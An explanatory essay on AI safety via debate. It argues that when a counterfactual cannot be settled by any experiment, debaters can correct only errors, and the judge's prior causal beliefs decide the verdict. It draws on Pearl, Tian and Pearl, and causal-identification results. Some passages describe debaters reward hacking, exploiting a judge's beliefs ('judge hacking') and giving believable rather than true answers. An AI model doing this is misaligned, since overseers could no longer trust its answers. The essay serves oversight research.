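# AI debate about counterfactuals that no evidence can settle, and the role of the judge's prior beliefs

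## How AI debate works and what a counterfactual claim asks

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one wins. Developers can train the systems by rewarding the winner. Over many debates, the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins, so they learn to argue honestly if honest arguments win. Researchers consider debate a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

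Suppose an unemployed woman took a job-training programme and then found a job. Someone might use an AI debate to examine whether she would have been unemployed without the programme. The claim that she would have been is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The judge can learn a good deal about the woman, the programme and the local employers, but nobody can observe what would have happened if she had skipped the programme. It is unclear how much a debate can help the judge, or how much of the verdict comes from what the judge already believed about why people find work.

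### The protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the game in five steps. Two agents, Alice and Bob, see a question. Each then states an answer. In this case, Alice says that the woman would have been unemployed, and Bob says that she would have found work anyway. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Alice might point out that the woman had applied for jobs for months without an offer, and Bob might reply that a large employer opened nearby in the week she finished the course. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. Finally, the game is scored as zero-sum, so whatever raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount.

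The 2018 version lets both agents give the same answer, so neither has to defend a wrong one. Later experimenters have often assigned each debater a side instead. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. In their study, that answer was wrong half the time.

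Debate training uses self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, as Go and chess programs have done. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model played both roles. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the scorer's mistakes.) As generator, the model wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, and as critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, which the researchers left unchanged, judged each exchange eight times. The generator's reward was the fraction of votes it won, and the critic's was the remaining fraction, so if the generator won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers chose mathematics so that they could compare the verdicts with known answers, which they kept out of the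 debate training. They think debate is most needed for tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research or trade-offs between values.

After training, the agent can give its opening answer without running the debate, as Irving and colleagues point out. The judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones, still affect users because the model was trained on them.

A debate does not have to cover every consideration. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and it stops when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. Because each debater picks the strongest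 move available, this path is evidence about the whole tree.

### What a refutation rests on

The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who lies lets the opponent win, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

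Refuting a lie normally ends with something the judge can check, such as a quotation. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters argued about short stories the judge had not read, and they could back a claim with a highlighted excerpt that the judge knew to be verbatim.

A debate may also be about a calculation. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number x, a count too long for the judge to repeat. She must also state how many of them lie below x/2. If her total is false, then her count for the lower half or the upper half is also false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after roughly as many rounds as x has binary digits, they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge only has to add, subtract and run that one test. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, given a suitable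 judge and perfect play, debates of manageable length can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The check can also be an observation. *AI safety via debate* describes a game in which the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Alice says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to defend "dog", says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals to the judge.

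The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* expresses the hope that whenever people rely on an answer, the argument for it should end at a point where a human fully understood why it is correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) similarly observes that work on scalable oversight generally assumes someone can certify the solutions to the problems it considers.

The assumption has much less support when a debate doesn't end in a claim the judge can check. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case: debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The woman's counterfactual is not quite as extreme, because her job applications and the local vacancies bear on it, but nobody can observe what would have happened. For questions that are too hard, *AI safety via debate* recommends that the judge reward an agent who admits ignorance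 and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. The danger is that this argument could always win, which would make debate useless.

Others have doubted the assumption on different grounds. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the question of whether it holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the known obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can efficiently produce an argument that the opponent cannot efficiently refute. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical devices sway human judges when the underlying facts stay the same. Counterfactuals that no evidence can settle pose a different problem. Even if every lie were easy to expose and every judge were immune to rhetoric, two honest debaters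 could still disagree and have no further evidence to offer.

### Three kinds of claim

Much evidence about the training programme is easy to mistake for an answer to the question about the woman. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining.

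Seeing covers patterns in the data as they stand, such as the share of programme participants who now have jobs. In symbols, this is P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where x was observed. A survey can measure this share, but the share might be high only because the keenest job-seekers sign up.

Doing covers what happens on average if someone intervenes, such as how many people would find work if the agency enrolled them whether or not they were keen. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone set x rather than observed it. A randomised trial can estimate this because a coin toss decides who enrols, so the groups are equally keen on average.

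Imagining concerns what would have happened in a case that is already over. Pearl writes this as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome y′. For the woman, x′ and y′ are the course and the job she actually had, while x and y are no course and no job. The expression therefore involves two histories of the same person, only one of which happened. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes counterfactual questions, which are about events that have already occurred, from questions about interventions, which are typically about future outcomes.

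Pearl explains that a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions at the other two levels, but a model that can answer those may not be able to answer counterfactual ones. For example, experimenters cannot rerun a drug trial on the people they treated to see how those same people would have fared untreated.

People can make some decisions without the third kind. An agency that cares only about how many people end up in work, for example, can decide on next year's budget from a good trial. But policy evaluators also ask whether a tax break caused last year's rise in sales (one of Pearl's examples), and civil courts ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" what the defendant did.

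Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, show why such questions arise whenever someone assesses a decision against its alternatives. They sort patients into four groups: those who survive with or without a treatment, those who die either way, those whom it saves and those whom it kills. A treated patient who lives may belong to the first group or the third, and the medical record is the same for both. The woman's employment record is ambiguous in the same way, because she may owe the job to the course or might have found one anyway. Averages can also hide the distinction, as in a constructed case Koch and Imai cite, where a treatment has the same average effect on men and women but is safe for the women and harmful for the men.

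Their bail example resembles the problem of overseeing AI advice. A court that detains a man until trial sees that he committed no crime in the meantime. The detention may have prevented a crime or burdened him for nothing, depending on what he would have done if released. Suppose an AI system had recommended the detention, or had recommended the training course to the woman's caseworker. A supervisor who scores the advice only by its outcome will reward the system for recommending detention for harmless people and courses for people who did not need them.

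*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) acknowledges that some scholars advise practitioners to value only outcomes that actually occur, and responds with a proof that preferences over counterfactual outcomes can be coherent. However, a supervisor can have coherent preferences about what would have happened and still have no way to find out what that was.

### How evidence should move a judge

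A judge's prior is the probability he or she gives to each rival claim before hearing the debate. Michael and colleagues had their judges write these probabilities down at the start and revise them every round. Because the stories were fiction the judges had not read, the priors were between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. Judges rarely start so close to even on questions about work, crime or medicine.

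Bayes' rule gives the correct revision. It is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. For example, records can settle whether the woman completed the course. One judge doubts that she did and puts the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, while another is inclined to believe it and puts them at 4 to 1, or 80%. Alice then produces a certificate. If 80% of people who finish can show one, and 4% of people who don't finish also can, through clerical error or forgery, the likelihood ratio is 80/4 = 20. Multiplying each judge's odds by 20 moves the doubting judge to 20 to 4, or about 83%, and the believing judge to 80 to 1, or nearly 99%.

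Alice then shows a signed register from the final day. We assume that this too is twenty times as probable if the woman finished as if she did not, and that the two documents are independent once we know whether she did. The odds become 100 to 1 and 1,600 to 1. The judges' probabilities began sixty percentage points apart and now differ by less than one point. Their odds still differ by the original factor of sixteen, but this difference no longer affects the verdict.

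All of this requires evidence that is more probable under one answer than the other. If both answers make the observations equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the evidence doesn't change any judge's prior odds.

### The thesis and two responses

That possibility is the basis of the thesis under examination. The thesis is that when no observation can settle a counterfactual, debate can at best expose errors and inconsistencies, such as a misquoted record, an arithmetic slip, or a premise that contradicts an earlier one. The judge's causal model then determines the verdict. This model is a set of assumptions about cause and effect from which one can compute an answer to the counterfactual. *AI safety via debate* raised a related worry about belief bias, the human tendency to rate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. The thesis goes further because it would apply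 even to a judge who reasons perfectly.

One response is that debaters are more capable than the thesis implies. They may know far more than the judge, and they can bring out evidence that both sides accept, or find a crux, a narrower question whose answer would change a party's view of the main dispute. One crux might be whether the firm that hired the woman ever hires people without the certificate. The essay *The limits of AI safety via debate* reports a related argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that a debater refuting a false account doesn't have to supply the true one at once and can keep exposing flaws. If most wrong accounts of the woman's prospects can be refuted this way, the judge's prior may have little effect on the verdict.

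The other response is that the thesis is right and the situation is worse than it suggests. Debaters train on verdicts, so they can learn which causal stories a judge already finds plausible and tell those. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* argues that sufficiently skilled debaters will exploit any difference between what is true and what persuades. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call exploiting a judge's beliefs and biases "judge hacking". An answer key can reveal judge hacking in mathematics, but there is no answer key for the case of the woman and her training course.

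## Why some counterfactuals cannot be settled by any evidence

Suppose an agency runs a randomised trial of the training programme with thousands of unemployed people. A coin toss decides who takes the programme, nobody drops out and the records contain no errors. Of those who take the programme, 50% find work, compared with 30% of those who don't. The programme therefore raises employment by 20 percentage points on average, and two honest debaters would agree on that. They could still disagree about whether a particular participant who took the programme and found a job would have been unemployed without it.

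### Two models of one trial

Everyone in the trial belongs to one of four groups, like the patients in Koch and Imai's example, and the records do not show which. Some people would find work with or without the programme. The programme helps others, who would find work only if they took it. It harms some, who would find work only if they did not take it, perhaps because they would have answered an advertisement that closed while they were in class. The rest would stay unemployed either way. Here are two models of how large the groups are:

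| Group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds work either way | 30% | 0% |
| Helped: finds work only with the programme | 20% | 50% |
| Harmed: finds work only without the programme | 0% | 30% |
| Never finds work | 50% | 20% |

Under Model A, 30% of people find work whether or not they take the course, and the course helps another 20%, who find work only if they take it. Under Model B, the course helps 50%, who find work only if they take it, and harms 30%, who find work only if they don't. Both models therefore predict an employment rate of 50% with the course and 30% without it.

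They also assign the same probability to every other possible result of the trial. If 1,000 people take the course, both models give each of them a 50% chance of a job, so the probability that 480 of them find work is the same under both, as it is for any other number. The same is true of the people who don't take it. The likelihood ratio between the models is therefore 1 whatever the result and however large the trial.

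The models give different probabilities that the participant with the job would have been unemployed without the course. Out of every 100 people who take the course, 50 find work. Under Model A, 20 of those 50 would otherwise have been unemployed, so the probability is 0.4. Under Model B, all 50 would have been unemployed, so the probability is 1.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity, or PN. It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both in fact occurred:

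PN = P(y′_x′ | x, y)

Here x means that she took the course and y means that she had a job, both of which are true, while x′ and y′ stand for no course and no job. The term y′_x′ means that she would have had no job if she had not taken the course.

Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2018) explain in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* why data can never fully override a Bayesian's prior over the possible group sizes. As the trial grows, the estimates of the two employment rates converge on the true rates for any prior that is not dogmatic. But many combinations of group sizes produce the same two rates, and the data do not change the relative probabilities the prior gave those combinations. Nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same person, so the data contain no information about how the two outcomes are related within a person.

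### The interval that the trial leaves open

Models A and B are the two ends of a range. Let h be the share of people whom the programme harms. Since 30% of people find work without it, the share who would find work either way is 0.3 − h. Since 50% find work with it, the share whom it helps is 0.5 − (0.3 − h), or 0.2 + h. The share who never find work is 0.5 − h. No group can be smaller than zero, so h can be anything from 0 to 0.3. The probability of necessity is the helped share divided by everyone who finds work with the programme:

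PN = (0.2 + h) / 0.5 = 0.4 + 2h

It therefore lies between 0.4 and 1, and each value in between belongs to a model that fits the trial perfectly.

Tian and Pearl give the general formula for cases without confounding. This condition means that the people who took the treatment and the people who did not would have fared equally well, on average, under the same treatment. A coin toss ensures this. The bounds are then:

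max[0, P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y | x), P(y′ | x′)] / P(y | x)

The helped group must be at least as large as the difference between the two employment rates, here 0.2. It cannot be larger than the group that finds work with the programme, 0.5, or the group that stays unemployed without it, 0.7. Dividing 0.2 and 0.5 by 0.5 gives 0.4 and 1 again. Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without data of another kind or a further assumption.

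The probability of necessity also varies across milder models than Model B, which may seem too strange to take seriously because nobody in it would find work both with and without the course. The probability is 0.5 if the programme harms 5% of people and 0.6 if it harms 10%. If a person's prospects with the course are assumed to be statistically independent of their prospects without it, the programme harms 15% of people and the probability is 0.7, but the trial supports independence no better than it supports Model A or Model B.

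A civil court usually asks whether something is more probable than not, and here the answer depends on whether the programme harms more than one person in twenty. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a relative risk above 2 as their criterion for responsibility. The relative risk is the rate of the outcome with the cause divided by the rate without it. When it exceeds 2, the lower bound on the probability of necessity exceeds one half. In the trial it is only 5/3, so the programme would fail this test. Dawid and colleagues warn against concluding that the probability is below one half, because the relative risk gives only a lower bound. In their example, 30% of people who take aspirin lose their headache within half an hour, and 12% of people who take nothing do. The relative risk is 2.5, so the probability that aspirin cured someone who took it and recovered could be anything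 from 0.6 to 1.

We could calculate the answer if we assumed that the programme harms nobody, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Then h would be zero, and everyone who would find work without the course would also find work with it. These people are 30 of the 50 who find work after taking the course. The course must have made the difference for the other 20, so the answer would be 0.4. Epidemiologists often report the corresponding figure for a disease as the fraction of cases attributable to an exposure. Tian and Pearl object that the figure means this only if there is no confounding and the exposure protects nobody, and that the literature rarely makes these assumptions explicit.

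Data can sometimes refute monotonicity. If the programme harms nobody, the employment rate in a population where people choose whether to enrol must lie between the trial's two rates, 30% and 50%. A survey of that population that found a rate of 25% or 60% would rule the assumption out. A rate of 40% would not confirm it, because the rate would also lie between 30% and 50% under Model B if people enrolled without regard to how they would fare. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) cites Charles Manski's observation that stronger assumptions make an estimate more informative but less credible.

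Even the interval applies directly only to a participant about whom the judge knows nothing else. Dawid and colleagues would apply it to the woman the debaters are arguing about only if she were comparable with the people in the trial and her decision to enrol revealed nothing further about her prospects. The second condition would fail if, for example, she enrolled because she had just lost hope of an offer. Data on subgroups of people like her can narrow the interval.

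### A lawsuit in which the data settle one question and leave another open

Other kinds of data can sometimes close the interval completely. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit against the manufacturer of a drug. Mr A took the drug by choice, to relieve a symptom of his disease, and died. The court has a randomised trial and a survey of patients who decided for themselves, half of whom took the drug. The table shows how many patients out of every thousand died in each group:

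| | Trial: drug | Trial: no drug | Survey: chose the drug | Survey: avoided the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

The manufacturer points out that the drug barely raised the death rate in the trial, and argues that speculating about who would have lived is metaphysical. The plaintiff replies that the trial covers patients in general, not people like Mr A, who chose the drug and died. Based on the trial alone, 2 of 16 deaths would be excess deaths, a share of 0.125, which is far too low to blame the drug.

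But combining the trial with the survey gives a probability of necessity of exactly 1. The trial shows that 14 patients in a thousand would die if nobody took the drug. In the survey, 28 in a thousand of those who avoided the drug died, and since they are half of all patients, their deaths amount to 14 in a thousand of the whole population. They therefore account for every death that would happen without the drug, so none of the patients who chose the drug would have died if they had not taken it. Those who did die, including Mr A, died because of it. Tian and Pearl suggest that terminally ill patients were, for some reason, avoiding the drug.

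The same figures leave a similar question open. Mr B avoided the drug and survived, and he wants to know whether it would have killed him. Tian and Pearl calculate that the probability is between 0.2% and 3.1%. They could narrow this to 0.2% only by assuming that the drug never prevents a death.

Tian and Pearl say that they contrived the numbers, and a small change in them would undo the result for Mr A. If 15 patients in a thousand had died in the trial's untreated group instead of 14, then one in a thousand of the whole population would be people who chose the drug and would have died without it. The same number died after choosing it. These could be the same people, in which case Mr A would have died anyway, or entirely different people, in which case the drug killed him. The bounds on the probability that the drug killed him would therefore widen from exactly 1 to anything between 0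 and 1.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. The theorem shows that the facts at one level almost always fail to determine all the facts at the level above. Knowing every pattern in the observed data would almost always leave some questions about interventions open, and knowing the result of every possible experiment would almost always leave some counterfactual questions open.

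They give an example in which the treatment has no average effect. The survival rate is 50% with or without it. Patient S took the treatment and died. In one model, half of the patients survive whether or not they are treated and the other half die either way, so S would have died anyway. In the other, half survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated, so S would certainly have lived without the treatment. Both models predict the same results for every observation and experiment, so no evidence can show whether S would have survived untreated.

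"Almost always" here means that a causal model drawn at random from all possible models of the same variables has zero probability of being one in which experiments determine every counterfactual. This holds for any smooth distribution, meaning one that doesn't concentrate probability on particular models. An event with zero probability can still happen, just as a dart has zero probability of hitting any exact point on a board but has to land somewhere. The exceptions include fully deterministic cases. If everyone who took the programme found work and nobody else did, the programme must have helped everyone, and the probability of necessity would be 1.

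The theorem describes the space of possible models, not how often investigators encounter each kind. Real mechanisms need not come from a smooth distribution, so a rule such as "this harms nobody" can be exactly true for physical reasons, even though a random draw from such a distribution would satisfy it with probability zero. The theorem also guarantees only that some counterfactual stays open, and someone could hope that it is never the one a court or a debate is about.

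Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, make that hope much less reasonable. They prove that experiments leave the probability of necessity open except in a topologically negligible set of cases, meaning one that contains no region of possible experimental results, however small. Mr A's case is one of these exceptions, which is why changing a single figure was enough to leave the probability open.

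Ibeling and Icard also ask whether an investigator could verify an assumption that would close the gap. Under their generous standard, the investigator may repeat every conceivable experiment without limit, and needs only a series of tests that rarely accept the assumption when it is false and become certain to accept it when it is true. They prove that no assumption that would license counterfactual conclusions in general can be verified even by this standard. A trial therefore cannot prove that a course harms nobody, though people may still have good reasons for thinking so, such as knowing that it takes one evening a week.

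### Unresolvable and merely unresolved

A counterfactual is unresolvable if the results of every possible experiment would still leave it open. Many questions are only unresolved, meaning that an experiment would answer them, but it is too late to run it, it would cost too much, or nobody is able or allowed to carry it out. If the agency had never run its trial, the average effect of the programme would be unresolved, and debaters would be arguing about something an experiment could in principle reveal. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* gives a complete procedure for telling the two kinds apart. The procedure determines whether experiments could reveal the probability of a given counterfactual and, if so, how to calculate it from their results.

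*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that looked unresolvable but turned out to be resolvable. The researchers trained neural networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which the ink colour always matched the size of the number. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, so those images could not show whether the networks relied on shape or colour. The researchers then edited single digits, and on 26% of the edits the networks' answers differed from labels based on shape. They used a method that picks edits for which the remaining explanations predict different outputs. It took an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to, provided that the true explanation was among the candidates.

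They could do this because a network can process the same image twice with only one digit changed, which nobody can do with a job-seeker. If the agency could send an employed participant back to the morning she enrolled and stop her from enrolling, she would end up unemployed every time under Model B and 40% of the time under Model A. A handful of reruns would be enough to tell the models apart.

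It is often hard to tell whether evidence can settle a counterfactual about a single historical event. *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* (Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011) compares what would have happened if someone had held her hand in a fire, if President Bush had rescued the bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, and if gravity had not existed. In the paper's model, a reasoner gives weights to many hypotheses, discards those that history has refuted, and works out what the rest imply about the alternative. People have tested hypotheses about fire so often that nearly all the remaining ones imply that the hand would burn. No observation bears on hypotheses about a world without gravity, so all of them remain, with their arbitrary initial weights. The Lehman question falls in between, because the crash of 1929 is an imperfect comparison but later rescues of other banks can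 still change what it is reasonable to believe about 2008.

Alignment researchers call information accessible if they have some way of getting an AI system to report it correctly. One way is to check the answers directly. Trainers can wait to see what Alice will say tomorrow, but they cannot look up what she is thinking. Experiments also let them check what people would do, but only under conditions that an experimenter can create. The other way is transfer, in which a system that has learned to answer questions trainers can check also answers related questions they can't check correctly. For example, a system trained to forecast the next day might have learned enough about how events unfold to forecast the next year. Trainers often can't be sure that it has, because a system can also learn to give the answers they will find believable.

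Transfer might work well for an unresolved question about training programmes. A system that had studied trials in a hundred towns could estimate the average effect in a town that never had one, and the agency could later run a trial there to check the estimate. But transfer would not help in choosing between Models A and B. They make identical forecasts, so a system could forecast the result of every trial perfectly using either one. If it then reported a probability of necessity of 0.4, this might only mean that its training favours simple models and that Model A was simpler to learn.

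### Whether there is a true answer

There might be a fact about what would have happened to the woman even if no evidence can reveal it. In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of what such a fact could be. On his account, "if she had skipped the programme, she would have been unemployed" is true if, among the possible worlds where she skips it, she is unemployed in those most similar to ours. He later explained that the most similar worlds avoid large violations of the laws of nature and match actual history exactly for as long as possible. In the woman's case, these are worlds where everything is the same until shortly before she enrols, when some small change keeps her at home, and events then follow the usual laws of nature.

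If she stays unemployed in all of those worlds, a verdict for Alice is correct, regardless of the judge's beliefs or the evidence. If she finds work in only some of them, then on Lewis's account both debaters are wrong, because it is false that she would have been unemployed and also false that she would have found work. Robert Stalnaker, who published a similar theory in 1968, would call both claims indeterminate.

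The debaters also have to agree on what skipping the programme means. She might have spent those weeks looking for work or taken a different course. Dawid and colleagues point out that courts sometimes decide such matters by policy. When public authorities sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, the companies could have argued that smokers save the health service money by dying young. Courts usually refused to hear this argument and compared the actual world with a hypothetical one in which people lived just as long but smoked less and were healthier. Two people can therefore disagree because they are comparing the facts with different alternatives, and specifying the alternative may resolve the disagreement without new evidence.

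Pearl prefers a structural account, which he considers simpler and clearer than one based on possible worlds. A causal model consists of equations that describe how each thing depends on others, plus background factors that cover everything else about the person and her circumstances. To evaluate the counterfactual, one keeps the woman's background factors as they were, replaces the equation for her enrolment with "not enrolled", and calculates whether she finds work. Bareinboim and colleagues add that the answer exists if some such model describes the situation, even if nobody knows which model it is.

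On the structural account, a verdict is right or wrong, but nobody can measure how often a judge gets it right. Suppose a judge hears the cases of many employed participants from the trial and always decides that they would have been unemployed without the course. These verdicts are correct 40% of the time under Model A and 100% of the time under Model B. A developer auditing the judge with only the trial's results could not determine which figure is true.

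The statistician Philip Dawid objected to relying on such facts at all, and Pearl (2000) quotes and answers his objections in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*. Dawid complained that nobody can observe counterfactual quantities or test assumptions about them, although the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He thought it fatalistic to suppose that each person has one fixed response to a treatment and another to its absence. He also proposed a rule, which he named Jeffreys's Law, that models which no observation can distinguish should not lead to different inferences. Models A and B break this rule, so by Dawid's standard the conflict between 0.4 and 1 is a reason to distrust the question rather than look for the better model.

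Pearl answers the charge of fatalism by saying that the background factors include everything, before and after the treatment, that might affect how a person responds. The response then follows from all the circumstances, as in any deterministic science, and doesn't have to be a fixed trait of the person.

He also argues that the objection about testing defeats itself. If a counterfactual conclusion has no practical consequences, basing it on an untestable assumption does no harm. If it has consequences, people can test the assumption by seeing how well their decisions turn out. For instance, someone who wonders whether aspirin cured her last headache can take aspirin for some future headaches and not for others. If people who recovered after taking it once benefit from it more often than average, this supports the claim that it cured them the first time.

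This reply works well for headaches, which recur in people who change little from one headache to the next. Pearl acknowledges that the test requires a person's characteristics to remain constant, and Tian and Pearl accept that this assumption is harder to justify in economics, where circumstances change quickly. The woman now has a certificate and a work history, and the employers in her town have changed too, so nobody can repeat the first experiment on her. The argument about consequences is also weaker for a single verdict. If a court orders a manufacturer to pay damages, both sides are greatly affected, but nothing that happens afterwards will show whether the court was right about what caused the death.

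The dispute continued when Pearl's *Causation and decision* (2022) compared the epistemological basis of Dawid's approach with that of causal graphs. Dawid replied in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2022) that Pearl had misunderstood his proposals. In *Comments on “Estimating Causal Effects” by Maldonado and Greenland* (2001), Glenn Shafer also rejects counterfactuals as a foundation for causal inference.

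In a similar disagreement in medicine, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to “Perspectives on ‘harm’ in personalized medicine”*, contrast two definitions of harm. The counterfactual definition depends on how each individual would have responded, which nobody can measure. The experimental definition depends only on the results of experiments. By the experimental definition, the training programme did not harm the participants as a group, since it raised their employment rate from 30% to 50%. By the counterfactual definition, it harmed nobody if Model A is true and 30% of them if Model B is true. An agency that uses the experimental definition can decide whether to fund the programme without choosing between the models.

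In later work, however, Dawid, Musio and Fienberg write that some form of counterfactual reasoning appears unavoidable when a court must decide what caused one person's outcome. They add that such a question may have no well-determined answer, and recommend reporting bounds on the probability. On this view, a judge in the woman's case who knew only the trial's results could defend saying that the probability is between 0.4 and 1, but not any single number within that range. The judge cannot give that answer in a debate where one side must argue that she would have been unemployed and the other that she would have found work.

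## What debaters can correct and what is left to the judge's prior

Suppose Alice and Bob argue the woman's case before a judge who knows the trial's results but nothing that sets the woman apart from the other participants. Alice says the woman would have been unemployed without the course, and the judge will rule for Alice if that is more probable than not. Capable debaters can correct any factual errors, faulty reasoning or contradictory beliefs the judge starts with. But the judge will still need a belief about how many people the course harms, which the trial does not measure.

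### Errors that argument can remove

False factual claims are the easiest to correct. If Bob says 45% of people found work without the course, Alice can show the judge the trial's records, where the figure is 30%.

An invalid step in an argument takes slightly longer to correct. Bob might argue that because the course raised employment by 20 percentage points, there is only a 20% chance that it made the difference for this woman. Alice can reply that the 20 points are a share of everyone who took the course, whereas the woman is one of the half of them who found work. The chance that the course made the difference for her is therefore at least 20 in 50, or 40%.

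Debaters can also show that two of the judge's beliefs cannot both be true. Suppose the judge accepts the trial but puts the probability of necessity at 0.3. Of every 100 people who took the course, 50 found work. At 0.3, 15 of those 50 would owe their jobs to the course and the other 35 would have found work anyway. But the trial shows that only 30 people in every 100 find work without the course. A judge who still accepts the trial must raise the probability to at least 0.4.

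Alice cannot use the trial to move the judge's estimate any further. The trial is consistent with probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 1, so a judge who settles on any of them has made no mistake that she could point out.

She might still find a contradiction elsewhere in the judge's beliefs. The probability of necessity is 0.4 + 2h, where h is the share of people whom the course harms. Suppose the judge thinks one person in ten is out of work because of the course, but puts the probability of necessity at 0.45. These beliefs conflict, because if h is 10%, the probability should be 0.6. The judge could raise the probability to 0.6 and rule for Alice, or lower h to 2.5%, keep the probability at 0.45 and rule for Bob. The judge has to change one of the two beliefs to be consistent, but logic doesn't determine which.

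In the game with the hidden photograph, Alice can refute Bob's lie about the blade of grass because the lie is, as *AI safety via debate* puts it, "hard to square with surrounding facts." Models A and B both fit every fact in the trial, so neither debater can refute the other's model this way, even though at most one is true.

### Why the trial leaves the odds unchanged

Since the likelihood ratio between Models A and B is 1, Bayes' rule becomes:

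posterior odds = prior odds × 1

A judge who starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of Model A ends with the same odds. The woman's own success doesn't change these odds, because under both models she had a 50% chance of a job once she took the course.

Consider two judges who take only these two models seriously. One gives Model A a probability of 0.8, and the other gives it 0.9. The probability of necessity is 0.4 under Model A and 1 under Model B, so each judge weights those figures by the probabilities of the models:

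0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46

The first judge rules for Alice and the second for Bob, though both accept the same facts, have heard the same arguments and have made no errors. For a judge who gives Model A a probability of p, the result is 1 − 0.6p, which is below one half when p is above 0.833.

The judges who disagreed about whether the woman had finished the course came to agree after seeing two documents. The two judges here start only ten percentage points apart, but no trial result could narrow that gap.

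The same thing happens if a judge also considers the models in between. The judge's answer is then 0.4 plus twice their expected value of h, so the verdict depends on whether that expected value is above 5%. It is 6% for the judge who gives Model A a probability of 0.8, and 3% for the other judge.

Trying to start from a neutral position doesn't avoid the problem, because judges can differ over what counts as neutral. One judge might spread belief evenly over every value of h from 0 to 30%, which gives an average of 15% and an answer of 0.7. Another might think it fair to give a probability of three quarters to the simple idea that the course harms nobody, and spread the remaining quarter evenly over the same range. That gives an average of 3.75% and an answer of 0.475.

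### The general form of the result

Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, describes the general pattern. He divides the unknown quantities in a problem into two parts. One part, φ, governs what the data look like. The other, λ, makes no further difference to the data for any given φ. In the trial, φ consists of the two employment rates and λ is the harmed share h. If D stands for the data, then:

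P(λ | φ, D) = P(λ | φ)

Before the trial, the judge had some belief about how large h would be if the two rates turned out to be 50% and 30%. After the trial establishes those rates, the judge still has exactly that belief.

The judge does learn something about h from the trial, because the two rates rule out any share above 30%. Gustafson calls this indirect learning. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, explain that the prior does not affect the ends of such a range. However much data there is, though, the prior still makes some parts of the range more likely than others.

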